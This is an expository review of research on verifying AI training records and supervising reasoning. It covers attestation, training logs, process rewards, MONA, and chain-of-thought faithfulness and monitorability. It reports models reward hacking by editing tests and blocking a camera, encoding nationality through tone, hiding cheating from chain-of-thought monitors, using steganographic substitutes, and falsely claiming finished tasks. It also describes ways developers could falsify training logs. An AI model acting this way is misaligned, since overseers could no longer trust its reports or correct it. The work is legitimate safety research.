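The chain of trust starts at the factory, where the manufacturer puts a private signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the security hardware hashes each layer of software before it runs, from the firmware up to the program that does the work. It combines these hashes one after another:

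new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

The final value is called the measurement, and a change to any layer changes it. The chip signs the measurement together with a fresh random number sent by the verifier, so the prover cannot reuse an old statement. The verifier then checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurement with the one expected for an approved program.

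Aguirre and Millet (2024) extend this to training in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*. Their system also records hashes of the training procedure, the data and the finished weights, so that the certificate connects particular inputs to a particular model. They call the result "irrefutable proof of model provenance", which is too strong. Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally expect a chip's attestation to fail against someone with unlimited physical access to it, and the prover usually owns the chip. Inspectors might detect the tampering afterwards, because most such attacks damage the chip. Cheating would be harder to detect if the manufacturer helped the prover, for example by certifying a key that the prover controls or approving firmware that leaves entries out of the log.

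A measurement also identifies a program without showing what the program does. Baker and colleagues describe a supposed training program that reads finished weights hidden in its data and copies them into the model. A chip could correctly attest that this program ran, every replay would match, and a succinct proof of its execution would be valid. Somebody therefore has to examine the code, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring it to have the structure of ordinary training, in which the weights change only through gradients.

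Signatures on ordinary documents have the same limit. If a developer signs the sentence "we did not train on this test", a valid signature shows that someone with the developer's key signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but the sentence may still be false. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show which website the report came from, but not whether the report is accurate. A signature still makes it hard for the developer to deny having made the claim if contrary evidence emerges later.

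Even the link between a signature and its signer depends on cryptography that may be broken. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. Anyone who breaks a signature scheme can forge statements that appear to date from years earlier, so records that must stay convincing for a long time should use the post-quantum standards.

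### What a true record can leave out

A developer who hands over a model with its training log may want to establish that the record is true, that it belongs to the submitted weights, and that nothing else was run. Replay, succinct proofs and attestation all address the first claim. But a true record may describe a different model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, as described, would let a scientist commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. The verifier can prevent this by checking that each segment's final hash matches the next segment's starting hash, and that the last hash matches the submitted weights.

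A dishonest developer could respond by hiding the join inside a single step that starts at a checkpoint from one run and ends at one from another. All the hashes would match, and only a replay of that step would expose the false record. Baker and colleagues consider random sampling unlikely to find such a join. They think it more promising to apply a test that takes little compute to every step, such as looking for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes.

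The log may also begin too late. A developer could train a model on forbidden data, call the result the "initial weights" and keep an honest record from then on. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. The verifier can regenerate these weights, and the seed is too short to encode a trained model. A succinct proof covering the whole run, from the seed to the hash of the final weights, would firmly link the record to the model. Replay gives weaker assurance. Shavit left open how to design a replay method that is both efficient and provably hard to fool. Two years later, Baker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which extra checks would rule out false records.

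Even a perfect record of one run does not show that there were no others. Suppose a developer declares run A and secretly carries out run B on different machines. The commitments, replayed steps, proofs and signatures for run A can be the same whether or not run B took place, so checking those records alone gives a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether it did. Shavit says that companies could publish hashed records of their large training runs without proving that they had trained no other models.

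Whether run B matters depends on the rule. A developer can comply with a rule that a particular model learn only from declared data even if run B exists, because the rule concerns one set of weights. A limit on the developer's total computing would also cover run B. Undeclared work can also contribute to a declared model. For example, a developer might secretly train a very large model, have it write millions of documents and then train a smaller model on them. The smaller model's log could list every document and give an accurate FLOP count but omit most of the computing behind the result.

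Hardware can reveal some omissions. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued, so that the verifier would notice if the prover withheld one. The verifier can also compare the declared work with the total capacity. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 650,000 of them, at most 70,000 remain for anything else. A developer could inflate the declared figure, for example by claiming it ran a job more times than it did, so the verifier needs evidence of how busy the chips were, such as power measurements. The calculation also leaves out any chips the verifier does not know about.

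## Experiments on rewarding reasoning steps

A verifier with complete training records could establish which grader scored a model's attempts, and so whether the developer kept a promise to reward sound steps. The promise matters only if rewarding steps changes how the model works, which experiments can test.

### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought in 2022, argued for supervising the steps an AI system takes. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, a developer trains a whole system on the quality of its final results. At the other, the system follows a series of steps that people can understand and supervise individually. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system of the second kind might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that weren't, and summarise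 the rest.

One argument for this design is that developers have no outcomes to train on for some tasks. They would have to wait thirty years to score a thirty-year forecast, but people can judge its steps today. The other argument is about safety. A measure of outcomes only approximates what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to raise the measure by tampering with a sensor than by doing the work. Stuhlmüller and Byun call supervising the process "safety by construction" because people would understand the role of every component.

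However, such a complex system may be no easier to make safe. Steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together, and a single step may come from a large neural network whose workings nobody can follow. Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument depends on limiting how much computation happens out of sight inside each component, which becomes harder as the steps become more ambitious. A commenter on their post also doubted that the design would last, because its maintainers would face strong pressure to train all the components together on the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun accept that this pressure exists. Early vision and language systems had more structure, and systems trained end to end replaced them.

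Researchers use "process supervision" to mean both grading the written steps and rewarding each action according to how good it looks at the time, regardless of what happens afterwards. A developer can do either without the other. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) use a hypothetical assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly to explain why the difference matters. If training rewards total satisfaction, the assistant may steer users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If training instead rewards each action only according to the users' rating of it, a later change in their preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it.

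### Grading the steps of mathematical solutions

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied the grading of written steps. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers, and a language model with 70 billion weights. For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate worked solutions written by people.

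The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, but the outcome-trained model more often made mistakes in reaching correct ones. Human raters read 200 solutions with correct answers from each model and found at least one wrong step in 19.8 per cent of the outcome-trained model's solutions, against 11.4 per cent of the other model's. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still gave the correct answer, 12.

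Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions. Outcome-supervised reward models learn from whether each solution's final answer was right, while process-supervised ones learn from labels on the steps. The researchers collected 9,856 human labels for the process-supervised kind. They used reward models to pick the best of 96 solutions and, in some runs, also to grade solutions during training.

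| How the researchers trained the model | How they chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers containing a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On its own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
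| On human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On its own solutions that an outcome reward model scored highest | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The outcome reward model did surprisingly well at reducing wrong steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that a model can recognise a valid step more easily than it can work out the final answer. They warn that this may hold only in subjects like mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The figures for wrong steps are also noisy. The 19.8 per cent could be as low as 7.9 if both raters had to find a mistake, or as high as 31.7 if only one did, and this range overlaps with the range for the 11.4 per cent.

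*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used far more labels and the harder MATH problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions by a model based on GPT-4, usually stopping at the first mistake. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had scored highly, because each contained a mistake the reward model had missed. The finished reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities, so a ten-step solution with each step at 95 per cent scores about 0.6.

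This reward model chose among many solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and 78.2 per cent of its choices had the right answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. Because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers, and process supervision again did better. They attribute its advantage to more precise feedback, since an outcome label shows only that a solution failed, and the reward model must infer where. The earlier DeepMind study had found little difference in final answers, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of labels.

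These scores count correct final answers and don't show how many of the chosen solutions contained invalid steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented the method as a way to train models to follow reasoning that people endorse while also improving performance, at least in mathematics. But the researchers used the reward model only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Such training would give that model many opportunities to learn the reward model's errors.

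### Step-level reward models in 2025 and 2026

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to reduce the number they need. One popular method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the result is right. Because the scores depend only on outcomes, this method has the same weakness as outcome supervision. In the competition problem from the first section, a solution that has wrongly reached 7/22 will still end with the correct answer, 29, nearly every time, so the method would give the mistaken step a very high score.

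Newer graders write out their reasoning before they judge. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trained one on as few as 8,000 step labels, and it outperformed older kinds of graders trained on orders of magnitude more labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains graders without ground-truth labels, including one that writes a rationale before judging each step.

For mathematical proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) grounds the grader in Lean, the proof-checking language. During training, the grader labels every step of a proof written in ordinary language and then gives an overall verdict. If the proof contains an error, the reward for the labels is:

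share of correct steps labelled correct × share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect

On a proof with eight correct steps and two incorrect ones, a grader that recognises six of the correct steps and one of the incorrect steps scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. A grader that called every step correct would score zero, so it could not look accurate just because most steps are sound. The overall verdict counts for 30 per cent of the total reward.

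Outside mathematics, the right label for a step is often unclear. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on graders of reasoning steps still focuses mostly on formal reasoning. Its grader judges systems that search for documents while they reason, and has to check both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved passages support that step. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), when a model carries out a long task with software tools, developers have to estimate the value of a single action from the final outcome.

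A learned grader also makes mistakes that training can exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) says step graders help models learn faster, but warns that a model trained directly on their scores can raise those scores without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned grader with fixed programs that check whether each part of a solution has the form it declared. These checks are harder to fool but cover less. For example, one could confirm that a step returned a fraction, but not that 9/20 was the right fraction.

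### Whether training needs step labels

Step labels might be unnecessary if final results already contain the same information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcomes needs at most moderately more data. They assume that every step has a hidden reward and that the recorded outcome is the sum of these. A learner can then look for the step rewards whose totals best fit the recorded outcomes, use them to fill in the missing step labels, and continue with any method designed for process supervision. With high probability, the error in predicting a new strategy's total reward is at most a constant times

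H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded attempts, N the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted chance of failure. Doubling the number of steps therefore calls for about eight times as many attempts. The cost grows, but not exponentially.

C measures how well the recorded attempts cover the steps that the new strategy takes. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the recorded attempts chose at random. Each option appears in half the attempts, so C is 2, but any particular sequence of 20 choices appears in only about one in a million. The theorem improves so much on earlier bounds because it requires the attempts to cover only individual steps, not whole sequences.

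Language models don't fit this setting well. Jia and colleagues note that when a model's situation is the whole text so far, covering the last step means covering the entire sequence, and the improvement disappears. The proof also requires the true reward function to be among the candidates. For a process rule, the most important assumption is that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards. This assumption fails for the solution that goes through 7/22, which a final-answer grader and a step grader score differently. The theorem therefore does not apply, and no amount of final-answer data would reveal the mistake.

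### Ignoring later results

Neither reward models nor this theorem address the second kind of process supervision, in which later results do not count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested it as a defence against reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. They were concerned with hacks spread over several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward and no single step looks wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages actions according to:

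reward now + expected later rewards

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

reward now + an overseer's approval

The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, and the overseer must give it without seeing what the action leads to.

In the first test environment, a model wrote test cases for a programming task, received a score for whether the tests were correct, and then wrote code that had to pass them. Suppose an easy set of tests and a thorough set would each score 0.9, but the code would score 1.0 on the easy set and 0.6 on the thorough one. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the easy tests, 1.9 to 1.5. MONA rewards the tests only for their own score, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to prefer easy ones. In the experiment, models under ordinary training did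 write correct but trivial tests and earned high rewards, but their code did badly on separate, better tests. MONA models earned less measured reward but wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, which they think may have affected what it learned.

The second environment is closer to the problem of checking a process from its output. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone, while a second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the rewritten texts almost never triggered the penalty, yet the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality.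 It had learned to convey nationality through tone, for example describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the score of the ordinarily trained model fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

The penalty seems to have contributed little to the concealment. In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so training rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

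The third environment was a small grid in which a program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. With a long enough planning horizon, the program learned to block the camera with one box and push in both boxes, but under MONA it pushed in only one.

The method works only if approval does not depend on what actually happens after a step. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of passing the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, and nationality began to affect decisions again. This requirement would rule out many automatic methods of labelling steps, including those that score a step by how often its continuations succeed.

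MONA also reduces performance. The Go program AlphaGo once played a famous move, move 37, that experts thought was a blunder until it proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it, because an overseer would not have approved of it in advance. MONA also does not prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as code that simply returns the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

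Both kinds of training used exactly the same scores, so a log of every reward would look equally proper to a verifier in either case. The verifier would need the part of the training program that decides which steps each reward counts towards.

### Penalising the reasoning text

A chain of thought often reveals reward hacking, so a developer may want to penalise the revealing passages. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (March 2025), reports what happened when OpenAI researchers tried this. The researchers first showed how useful the chain of thought is to a monitor without such a penalty. During training, one of OpenAI's most advanced models had learned two ways to make programming tasks count as solved without solving them. GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, caught 95 per cent of these hacks when it could read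 the chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model to make programs pass a set of tests. They instructed it not to edit the tests, but it was able to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once they undid the edits. When rewarded only for passing, the model learned to cheat often and usually wrote down its plan first. A monitor that read only the chain of thought eventually caught nearly all of the cheating.

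The researchers then rewarded the model only when the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. The model cheated less and produced more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In one example, the model discussed plausible repairs to the program in its chain of thought, then changed a test so that it would always pass.

Early in training, the penalty had increased genuine solutions without increasing cheating. The researchers could tell when this changed only because undoing the edits gave them a separate measure of cheating. A developer without one would have seen the monitor flag less cheating and the reasoning look cleaner, with no sign that the monitor had stopped working. However, the hacks were simple, and a monitor that also read the model's actions would have detected the edited tests. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues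 expect complicated hacks to be harder to carry out without revealing them in text, though they also expect models to get better at doing so.

They classify this penalty as a form of process supervision and write that it complicates the usual view of the method as safer and easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) accordingly advised developers against strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, less than two years after the company had promoted rewards for reasoning steps. The two positions are partly compatible. The 2023 grader looked for mathematical mistakes, and removing one usually improves the solution, whereas the 2025 monitor looked for statements of intent, which a model can stop making without changing its behaviour.

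A model can also keep its reasoning and change the wording. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised a small model for using certain words that it needed in its working. The model learned to replace them with other symbols and kept solving the problems by the same method. In one task, accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 55, close to chance, when the researchers inserted fixed symbols at the start of the working, so the model was evidently relying on the replacements. In another, it used the same scheme for words that training had never penalised. The checker was only a list of forbidden words, and Skaf and colleagues point out that a better monitor may be able to read reasoning that a weaker one misses.

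### Spillover from rewards on the output

Grading only the output, the obvious remedy, can still change the reasoning, an effect called spillover. In *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from July 2025, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, posting under their forum names, penalised models for mentioning in their final output that they had cheated on a task. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. Rohin Shah, who also worked on MONA, commented that the cheating probably required little or no reasoning and that a model could have learned habits specific to the experiment's single task.

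A follow-up, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, identifies two causes. First, a model trained to write safe-looking outputs may learn to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, the reasoning influences the output that follows it. Suppose the output mentions a shortcut 80 per cent of the time when the reasoning mentions it, and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. If outputs that mention the shortcut are penalised, attempts whose reasoning mentions it are penalised four times as often as other attempts, and training makes such reasoning rarer even though no grader has read it. The researchers propose a remedy for each cause. According to their summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, the remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor, with equal or better task performance, in two of three settings.

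Obfuscated reasoning can carry over to new tasks. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks* reports that a small model trained against a monitor of its reasoning kept hacking rewards on tasks it had not been trained on, while the monitor flagged almost nothing. It also reports that supervising only outputs can produce obfuscation that generalises. The published graphs for training against the monitor show the clearest examples from four runs, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

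Reasoning can become uninformative even when training does not penalise anything it mentions. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models on identical prompts. In each pair, one model's reward matched the instructions and the other's contradicted them. Depending on the task, the faulty reward favoured exceeding the stated word limit, preferring one company's model when judging two equally good responses, or writing code that passed some tests but failed others. By the end of training, the models with the faulty reward were hacking in 87 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 5 per cent for the others. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. In the length task, the reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, yet the answers could be three times that length.

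This seems to conflict with the OpenAI experiment, in which a model trained only on test results openly wrote down its plans. The results may differ because editing a test file takes some planning, whereas a model can learn the hack of writing longer answers as a habit, without planning. If so, a chain of thought is most useful for monitoring behaviour that the model cannot manage without it.

Yan and Hewitt partly remedied this by having a language model study sample attempts and their rewards, guess what was being rewarded, and describe it in the training prompts. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The trained model then sometimes stated the aim explicitly in its reasoning, as in "We need to produce buggy solution".

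Other researchers reward openness directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses training to strengthen the link between reasoning and output. On its safety benchmarks, this made models easier to monitor and shortened their reasoning, while rewarding longer reasoning did not help. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives the highest reward to responses that follow an influence planted in the prompt and cite it as the reason. A judging model assesses the answer and the reasoning in separate calls, seeing only one of them each time. These results suggest that pressure on the reasoning text can help when it rewards disclosure. However, a model that would have given the same answer without the influence earns the same reward for citing it, so the judge can confirm that the explanation is present but not that it is true.

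### What a step reward enforces

Training on step scores makes a model more likely to write steps that its grader scores highly. In mathematics, the steps a careful grader approves are usually valid, which is consistent with the fall in wrong steps that Uesato and colleagues measured. When a grader looks for forbidden thoughts, a model that has them but leaves them out of its text earns the same score as a model that never had them. A verifier with a perfect training log could replay the grader and confirm every score, but this would show only that the steps had looked right to that grader.

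A grader that never misjudged a step would still be judging only the written text. Ought's later paper *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) acknowledges that nobody can verify that a chain of thought was causally necessary for the answer. To test the connection between the reasoning and the answer, researchers have to change the reasoning or the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

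## Experiments on whether written reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought that derives 9/20 and ends in 29 can differ from how the model produced the answer in three ways. The model may have arrived at 29 before it wrote anything and then produced a derivation to fit. It may have used the extra computation from writing a long text to do calculations that the text does not describe. Or the wording may carry information that readers cannot see, for instance in the choice between two synonyms. When a researcher changes the prompt or the text, the model should respond differently depending on which of these happened.

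| Failure | Test | Result that suggests the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model fixes the answer first and makes up the text | Plant a hint in the prompt, or cut or alter the text | The hint changes the answer but the text never mentions it, or the answer survives when the text changes |
| The text supports computation without describing it | Delete the reasoning and put filler, such as rows of dots, in its place | Filler raises accuracy as the reasoning did |
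| The text carries hidden content | Paraphrase the text | Accuracy falls although the meaning is the same |

### Planted hints

In the hint test, a researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer changes to that option, the researcher looks for the hint in the chain of thought. Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using biased worked examples as the hint. The answers followed the bias but the explanations gave other reasons, according to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

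Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes the same test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason in writing before they answer. The hints included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an option, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

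The right denominator for these percentages is the number of answers the hint changed. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, the hint changes 200 of its answers, and 50 of those 200 chains of thought mention the hint. The rate is 25 per cent. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 5 per cent, but the model may have ignored the hint in the other 800 cases, and a chain of thought that leaves out an unused hint is accurate.

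The two prompts differ only in the hint, so if adding it makes the model choose the hinted option more often, and the increase is larger than chance would explain, the hint must have caused it. A chain of thought that justifies the new answer without mentioning the hint has therefore left out something that helped produce that answer. This does not show that the omission was deliberate, since the model may be unable to report the hint's influence.

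A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of its answers may match a hint by chance. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) works through a case with four options. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks the hinted option 25 per cent of the time. With the hint, it picks that option 85 per cent of the time. The hint adds 60 percentage points, so at least 60/85, or about 71 per cent, of the answers matching the hint are due to it. If 25 per cent of the chains of thought behind those answers mentioned the hint, the model would have used the hint without saying so in at least 46 per cent of them. Both figures are minimums, because the hint may also have prompted some answers that the model would otherwise have reached by guessing. The figures also can't be used to identify which individual answers were affected.

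Anthropic tried to get its model to mention hints more often by training it on hard mathematics and programming problems, where a chain of thought would be more useful, and rewarding only results. Mentions of hints rose at first, by 63 per cent on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another, but levelled off at 28 and 20 per cent. In a separate experiment, training rewarded wrong answers that matched planted hints. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the test settings its chain of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time. For example, when a question asked which of four things increases cancer risk and a hint pointed to fish, the model might write a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

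All of these experiments used multiple-choice questions with artificial hints, and the models could probably have answered many of the questions without writing out any reasoning. The test also becomes less informative as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that it works only on models that fall for the hint, which newer models do less often. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable test dedicated to faithfulness.

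### Cutting, altering and paraphrasing the text

Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the question. A model with 175 billion weights answered multiple-choice questions from eight tests, writing 100 chains of thought for each question. The researchers cut each chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, asking the model for an answer each time. The full chain changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three tests of school-level science, but more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

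On the easiest science test, the model scored 96 per cent with or without a chain of thought. On AQuA, a chain of thought raised its score from 28 to 43 per cent. But a chain of thought can change answers without improving them. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, it changed answers more often than on any test except AQuA, yet raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's working. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, so 7.2 per cent of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the working, the model calculated 6 per cent. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent, which evidently means its answer depended on the written working.

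An altered step can also mislead the researcher, because the model may be reacting to an unnatural passage and not to the content of the step. *LIFT* (2025) therefore includes a test that only cuts. It compares the probability of the answer given the full text with its probability given only the steps before the cut:

log(probability with the full text) − log(probability with the earlier steps)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the difference in log probability is log 3, or about 1.1. This shows a loss of confidence even when the most likely answer stays the same.

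Lanham and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helped a model only by giving it more computing time. They replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, and accuracy did not improve. To check for information hidden in the wording, they had another model paraphrase the opening sentences of the reasoning without seeing the question, then let the first model continue. They paraphrased only the opening because the last sentences usually state the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably carried little information. These two results apply to one model from 2023. However, a small model that Skaf and colleagues trained to avoid a list of words came to depend on substitute symbols.

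On seven of the eight tests in the same study, a model with 13 billion weights relied on its chain of thought more than the 175-billion-weight model did. On addition problems, reliance fell as models got larger and as the sums got easier.

All these tests measure whether the text affects the answer, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. A model could use every line of its derivation of 9/20 and still have chosen that derivation because of a leaked answer. A text written after the model had settled on its answer could also describe correctly how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent knowledge of the model's real reasoning, so they could not say how much weight each test deserved. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) compared such metrics with known ground truth and reached the conclusion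 stated in its title.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation that identifies what a model's decision depended on should help an observer predict what the model will do when the question changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested this by having people read a model's explanation and guess the model's answers to related questions. The explanations often misled them about the model, and plausible explanations were no better for prediction than implausible ones.

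Mayne and colleagues added a comparison with predictions made without the explanation. Their 18 models answered yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained each answer. Five models, four of which were also among the 18, then predicted the answer for a similar record, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

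(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B, prediction accuracy rose from 71.2 to 81.4 per cent, closing about 36 per cent of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, over 7,000 pairs of questions.

Some of this gain has little to do with self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, prediction improved almost as much. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with borrowed ones. Across the families, models' own explanations had a statistically solid advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but most of the predictive value comes from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

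The researchers classed between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. An explanation can count as highly misleading even if the predictors would have been wrong without it, so these explanations may not have caused all of the errors.

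The headline scores are for explanations addressed to the user. The researchers could also read the Qwen 3 models' full chain of thought, which helped prediction less than the explanations did. It was about five times as long, and the models had not been asked to pick out the factors that mattered. The scores are also averages from settings where a model had no obvious reason to misreport. On the moral dilemmas the average was only 6 per cent, and for several small models the explanations made prediction worse.

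### Measuring monitorability

For many purposes, a checker needs much less than a complete account of the computation. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A reader who knows that fact can still follow the reasoning. The paper therefore measures how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict one specified property of the model's behaviour.

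Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it flags by the share of other cases it correctly passes. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of real cases and passes 95 per cent of the others scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25. In hint tests, nobody knows exactly which cases are real, so they divide the flagged share by the minimum share that the hint must have caused. In the example with four options, a monitor that flags 25 per cent of hinted answers gets 25/71, or about 0.35, for that part of the score.

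The full set has 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some change the prompt, as hint tests do. Others are based on a property of the result, such as whether a model has passed the tests for an impossible programming task, which it can do only by cheating. The third kind, process evaluations, comes closest to checking a process rule. Experts choose problems with hard-to-guess answers and list every known method of solving them. In one problem, the model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its average lifetime and the distance it travels in the laboratory. The experts found three methods, each using different results from relativity. When a model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of the listed methods in the model's text.

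This design works only if there is no other way to reach the answer. The competition problem from the first section would not qualify, because 7/22 also leads to 29. An expert list of routes may also miss a valid one. A model can also follow a valid route and then make an arithmetic error, so wrong answers are not clear examples of invalid reasoning. These evaluations therefore cannot measure false alarms.

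Guan and colleagues report in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that most of the reasoning models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability. But monitors struggled on two tasks. They did very badly at telling whether a user's opinion had swayed a model's judgement of a personal dispute, and they missed cases in which a model with broken tools falsely reported that it had completed a task. The researchers think this lie requires little or no reasoning.

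Small samples can produce false trends. In one training run, monitorability seemed to fall late in the run on a test that gave the model a reason to answer wrongly. Guan and colleagues re-examined the data and found that the model had mostly stopped responding to that reason, so the monitor usually had nothing to detect. They had kept every question on which the reason seemed to have an effect, but with only 30 attempts per question in each condition, about half of the questions with no real effect will appear to have a positive one. They now choose questions using some of the attempts and calculate scores from the rest. With this method, too few questions remained late in the run to report a score.

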